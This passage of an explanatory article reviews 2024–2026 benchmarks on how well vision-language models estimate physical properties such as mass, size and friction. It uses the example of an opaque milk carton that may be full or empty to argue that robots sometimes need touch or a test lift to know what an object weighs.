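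In *MG-VQA*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in simulation, asking eight VLMs 600 questions about cluttered tables. Models that could analyse the scene but not touch it averaged 37.6%, barely above the 32.7% for answering without an image. When they could also grasp and push objects, the average rose to 56.8%. GPT-6 Astra improved from 42.5% to 83.0%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only from 34.2% to 41.5%.

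Kwon's team made GPT-4 ask for five rounds of photographs, but these models had to decide whether to keep searching. The weaker ones often answered too early, for example by counting only the batteries they could see. Repeated reminders to search raised Kimi K3's average from 56.7% to 66.0%. The same reminders made Opus 4.8 move objects more often, but its score stayed at 41.5%.

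## Do newer models still need a robot to supply what they lack?

A one-litre milk carton weighs roughly 30 grams empty and a little over a kilogram full. If it is opaque and closed, it can look the same from every side whether it is full or empty, so the extra camera angles that Kwon's team gave their robot would not help.

Roboticists could wait for better VLMs, which may be able to detect small clues, such as a torn seal, and better estimate what objects usually weigh. Or they could have the robot touch or lift the carton. Results from 2025 and 2026 favour waiting for many ordinary objects, but not for the carton.

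### How much have models improved?

In *PhysBench* (2025), Chow, Mao and colleagues tested VLMs on 10,002 questions about objects' properties, their spatial relationships, scenes and physical events. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answered 49.49% correctly, while people scored 95.87%. *OmniFysics* (2026) reported 64.4% for GPT-5 and 56.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so GPT-5 closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and people. Newer leading models don't seem to have published scores on this test, but the gap in late 2026 is probably smaller.

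Small models have improved too. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with four billion parameters that scored 50.07%, about level with GPT-4o. Part of its training resembles Gao's approach but uses numbers instead of comparisons. A commercial model estimated the mass, stiffness, friction and other properties of each object in a photograph. Software then compared the estimates with typical ranges from handbooks and product specifications, which covered 1,209 combinations of object and material. If an estimate fell outside its range, the commercial model revised it once. If the second estimate also failed, the team discarded the object.

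Adding these data raised the score on a test of numerical estimates from 31.25 to 38.72 but barely changed the PhysBench score (46.64 to 46.72). The range check removes mistakes, but it can also remove objects that really are unusual, so the model mainly learns typical values. Liu's team therefore call the model's figures "prior-informed estimates rather than measurements".

Even very strong models still make simple visual mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A robot could use that kind of clue to tell a hot drink from an empty mug. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants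 of each question.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The team chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so a robot in a kitchen wouldn't necessarily have the same error rates. But a planner that queries a VLM about every object on a table needs consistent answers, and longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce them.

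### Measuring or guessing?

Most of PhysBench's questions about physical quantities are comparisons, like the relational grounding in PhysObjects, but choosing a grip force requires a number. Sadigh co-authored *SpatialVLM* (2024), which addresses part of this problem by generating questions and answers from internet images to teach VLMs to estimate quantities such as length.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, tested whether VLMs can estimate size, speed and acceleration from video. Each of the 3,355 questions supplies one true quantity, which fixes the scale of the picture. For example, a billiard ball is 57.4 mm wide. If it spans 41 pixels, each pixel represents 1.4 mm, and a ball that crosses 500 pixels in a second is moving at 70 cm/s. (This simple version assumes that the balls stay at the same distance from the camera.)

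Answers earn partial credit according to how many of ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, they fall within. An answer that is off by 22% falls within six and scores 0.6. On the team's own leaderboard, which uses a scale of 0 to 100, the best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 53.1 and people averaged 55.6. Neither score is high, but the model's is hard to reconcile with a remark by Tiange Xiang, one of the lead researchers, in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), that the best models "rarely perform better than chance" at such estimates.

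The more serious criticism is about how the models got their answers. The team removed the video in one test, and in another kept it but multiplied the supplied quantity by some factor, which also changed the correct answer.

| Model | Video and true quantity | No video | Video and altered quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
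| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

GPT-5.1 kept about 70% of its score without the video, and GPT-5 scored higher without it. Most models' answers stayed close to typical real-world values even when the supplied number implied a different answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini did make some use of the video, but much of their performance came from general knowledge. Asking GPT-5.1 to calculate step by step halved its score to 27.7, because early errors in measuring pixels grew in later steps.

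General knowledge helps a robot when the object is typical. It helps less with the carton, because 30 grams and a kilogram are both typical weights for a carton.

Looking up the missing property doesn't avoid this problem. In *TriPhysBench*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 410 questions that combine video with outside information. To answer one, a model must calculate the kinetic energy of a person's hand, using the wrist speed from the video and the mass of a hand from a reference source. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.38% correctly. Common errors included choosing the wrong quantities and drawing the wrong final conclusion. After training on complete worked solutions, including searches and calculations, a smaller model scored 58.18% on videos it had not seen, compared with 51.14% for GPT-5.5. So models can get better at finding and using reference values, but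 a reference source that lists the masses of full and empty cartons doesn't show whether a particular carton is full.

### Estimating mass by eye

Mass is the property that matters most for the carton, and one team has compared VLMs' estimates with a weighing scale. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides. The objects weighed between about a gram and 5 kg, and half of them weighed less than about 80 grams. The score for each estimate is the smaller of two ratios:

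score = min(true mass / estimated mass, estimated mass / true mass)

A perfect estimate scores 1. For a 100-gram object, estimates of 50 and 200 grams both score 0.5.

The team also tried three ways of adding information to the images. In the first, a detector drew a box around the object. In the second, software marked the object's width and height, calculated using a depth sensor. For example, an object 150 pixels wide and 0.4 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 150 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.06 m wide. In the third, an image generator drew what the object might look like cut open.

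| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.721 | 0.778 |
| Box around the object | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| Scale marks | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Imagined cross-section | 0.738 | 0.796 |

These are good results for estimates made without touch. A score of 0.806 corresponds to estimating a 100-gram object at about 81 or 124 grams. The results also support the case for waiting for newer models, since the newer model with no help did better than the older one with any of the three aids.

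Gemini estimated the mass of a pair of kitchen tongs at 120 grams by multiplying an estimated volume of 100 cubic centimetres by a density of 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre for nylon and silicone. This works when the visible material runs all the way through. The volume of a closed carton is also easy to estimate, but the density of its contents is unknown. The cross-section can't supply it, because the image generator produces the interior from a view of the outside alone. Yokomizo and colleagues acknowledge that appearance alone doesn't determine mass, and they found that the generator sometimes drew objects that did not exist, which made the mass estimates too high.

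Their score implies a limit on how well any model could do. Suppose a robot meets many identical-looking cartons, half of them empty (30 grams) and half full (1,060 grams). A model that always answers 30 grams scores 1 on the empty cartons and 0.03 on the full ones, an average of about 0.51. Always answering 1,060 grams gives the same average. Anything in between does worse; for example, 178 grams scores only 0.17 on both. If the images really are the same, training cannot raise the average above 0.51. A better model may find a slight difference between them, for example that empty cartons tend to stand next to the bin, but only if the camera recorded it.

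### What contact adds

A robot can quickly tell whether the carton is full or empty by lifting it. An empty carton pulls down on the gripper with about 0.3 newtons and a full one with about 10.4, a difference that even a crude force sensor can detect.

Sadigh's lab was already studying physical contact before the two language-model papers. *Learning Visuo-Haptic Skewering Strategies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Sundaresan, Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022) presents a system that picks up food with a fork for people who need help eating. Firm and soft foods call for different movements, and a camera image doesn't always show which is which. The robot first touches the item with the fork. A neural network then uses the force reading and a camera image to choose between vertical and angled skewering, and the robot completes the movement without starting again.

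The robot succeeded in 71% of 69 attempts across six plates of food, and did better than versions that lacked vision, lacked touch, or could not adjust after contact. It used no language model, and its network only had to choose between two movements. For that choice, the robot got the missing information with very little extra effort, because it had to touch the food anyway.

Other researchers have connected touch to language. In *Octopi* (2024), Yu, Lin and colleagues used a sensor in which a small camera films a soft pad from behind as it deforms against an object. A language model uses this video to answer questions about properties such as hardness and roughness. A successor, *Octopi-1.5* (2025), can combine touches on several parts of an object and look up similar examples from earlier touches. Touch could reveal ripeness that an avocado's skin hides. But the robot needs the right action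 as well as a sensor, because a light touch on the carton mainly measures the cardboard, while a squeeze or a lift tells more about the contents.

Watching objects move is a partial substitute for touching them. Liu's team connects OmniFysics-Nano-V2 to a physics simulator, which uses the model's estimates of mass, friction and bounciness to predict how objects should move. Software compares the prediction with the observed motion and corrects the estimates, although the team does not measure how much this helps. But a box sliding freely across a floor slows at a rate that depends on friction and not on mass, so video of the slide would not show whether the box was full.

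Interaction also helps only if the model can interpret the result. *PhysMind* (2026) tested models on simulated videos in which objects' behaviour depends on hidden mechanical properties. The videos come in pairs that start the final phase with the same arrangement but end differently because one hidden property differs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both endings. GPT-5.5 predicted both for 22.4% of pairs, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. The paper's own system, which turns the video into a simulation, reached only 27.1%.

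Some models benefit more than others from running their own experiments. In *PhysMent* (2026), language models solved physics problems by using a simulator over several rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as the limit on rounds increased to 20, while GPT-5.5's peaked at 51.4% with a limit of five. DeepSeek R1 was right nearly as often as GPT-5.5 on average, but relied more on prior knowledge and less on the simulator. The gains may be smaller on a robot because real force sensors give noisy readings, while a simulator's are clean. Models differed similarly in Bhat's tests, where permission to move objects helped GPT-6 Astra far more than Claude Opus 4.8.

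### The first grip

One good reply to the case for contact is that a robot must set its initial grip force before it touches the object, as Yokomizo and colleagues point out. The object slips if the force is too low and may bend or break if it is too high. A force sensor can correct the grip only after contact, so the robot first needs some visual estimate.

If a gripper holds the carton between two fingers and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with a force about equal to the carton's weight, which is 0.3 newtons when empty and 10.4 newtons when full. Gripping a full carton with the force suited to an empty one would let it slip, and the reverse mistake might crush an empty carton.

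Yokomizo's team tested their mass estimates on a real arm by using them to set the grip force. In their example, the estimate from an older method based on 3D reconstruction made the grip too weak to lift the object, while PhysQuantAgent's estimate let the robot hold it. They give no success rates, so the example shows that the method can work but not how reliably. The gripper also closed slowly until it detected the object, so the robot was already using contact to find the object's width.

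For most objects, it makes sense to start from the visual estimate and correct it after contact. For the carton, even the best single estimate would be a poor starting point. It would be more useful for the VLM to give both possible weights, 30 grams and a kilogram. The robot could then grip gently, try a small lift, and tighten its grip if the carton began to slip.

### Models that output movements

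In the systems described so far, a planner queries a VLM or a sensor. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) skip this exchange. Developers usually start with a VLM and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, each with camera images, an instruction and the movements that followed. The model learns to output the next movement the way an LLM outputs the next word. If the recordings show robots handling glasses gently, the model can learn to do the same without anyone naming the property "fragile".

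Sadigh has also contributed to this work, as one of 18 co-authors of *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Its developers trained the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA model on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed model about eight times its size. The generalist robot policies Sadigh spoke about in 2025 are models of this broad kind.

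A less direct approach is to let an ordinary VLM choose where the robot should touch or move an object. *ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 VLMs on 12,617 multiple-choice questions of this type, including where to pick up a piece of cloth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most of them but was still clearly worse than people. Models with higher scores also tended to choose better actions in seven tasks on a real robot arm, so the questions seem to measure something useful. But the questions cover where and in what direction to move, not how hard to press.

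Many VLAs have the same limitation. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from the DeepCybo team, learned first from about 30,000 hours of video of people at work and then from robot, simulation and human recordings. It predicts 16 steps of movement at a time, each described by ten numbers: three for the hand's change in position, six for its rotation and one for how far the gripper is closed. None of these numbers specifies a force, and the model receives images, an instruction and recent movements but no touch readings.

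The DeepCybo team's eight-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of spatial understanding, planning, pointing and related skills, close to GPT-6 Astra's 73.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash's 73.0. That is impressive for its size, although the team ran the other two models with little reasoning time. The team illustrates the movements with examples but does not report how often a robot completed a task with them, so the scores don't show whether the model would handle a full carton differently from an empty one.

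Xu's experiments suggest that it might not, since most of the VLAs in them lifted full containers in the same way as the originals. More demonstrations would not necessarily solve this. If full and empty cartons look identical in the training data, a model that sees only images can't tell which movement to use before the lift. Recent movements might help it infer the weight once the lift has begun, for example if the arm rises more slowly than usual. Force or touch readings would be a more direct signal. *Tactile-VLA* (2025) adds touch to the model's inputs and uses a controller that regulates both position and force, which lets the robot change its approach after contact.
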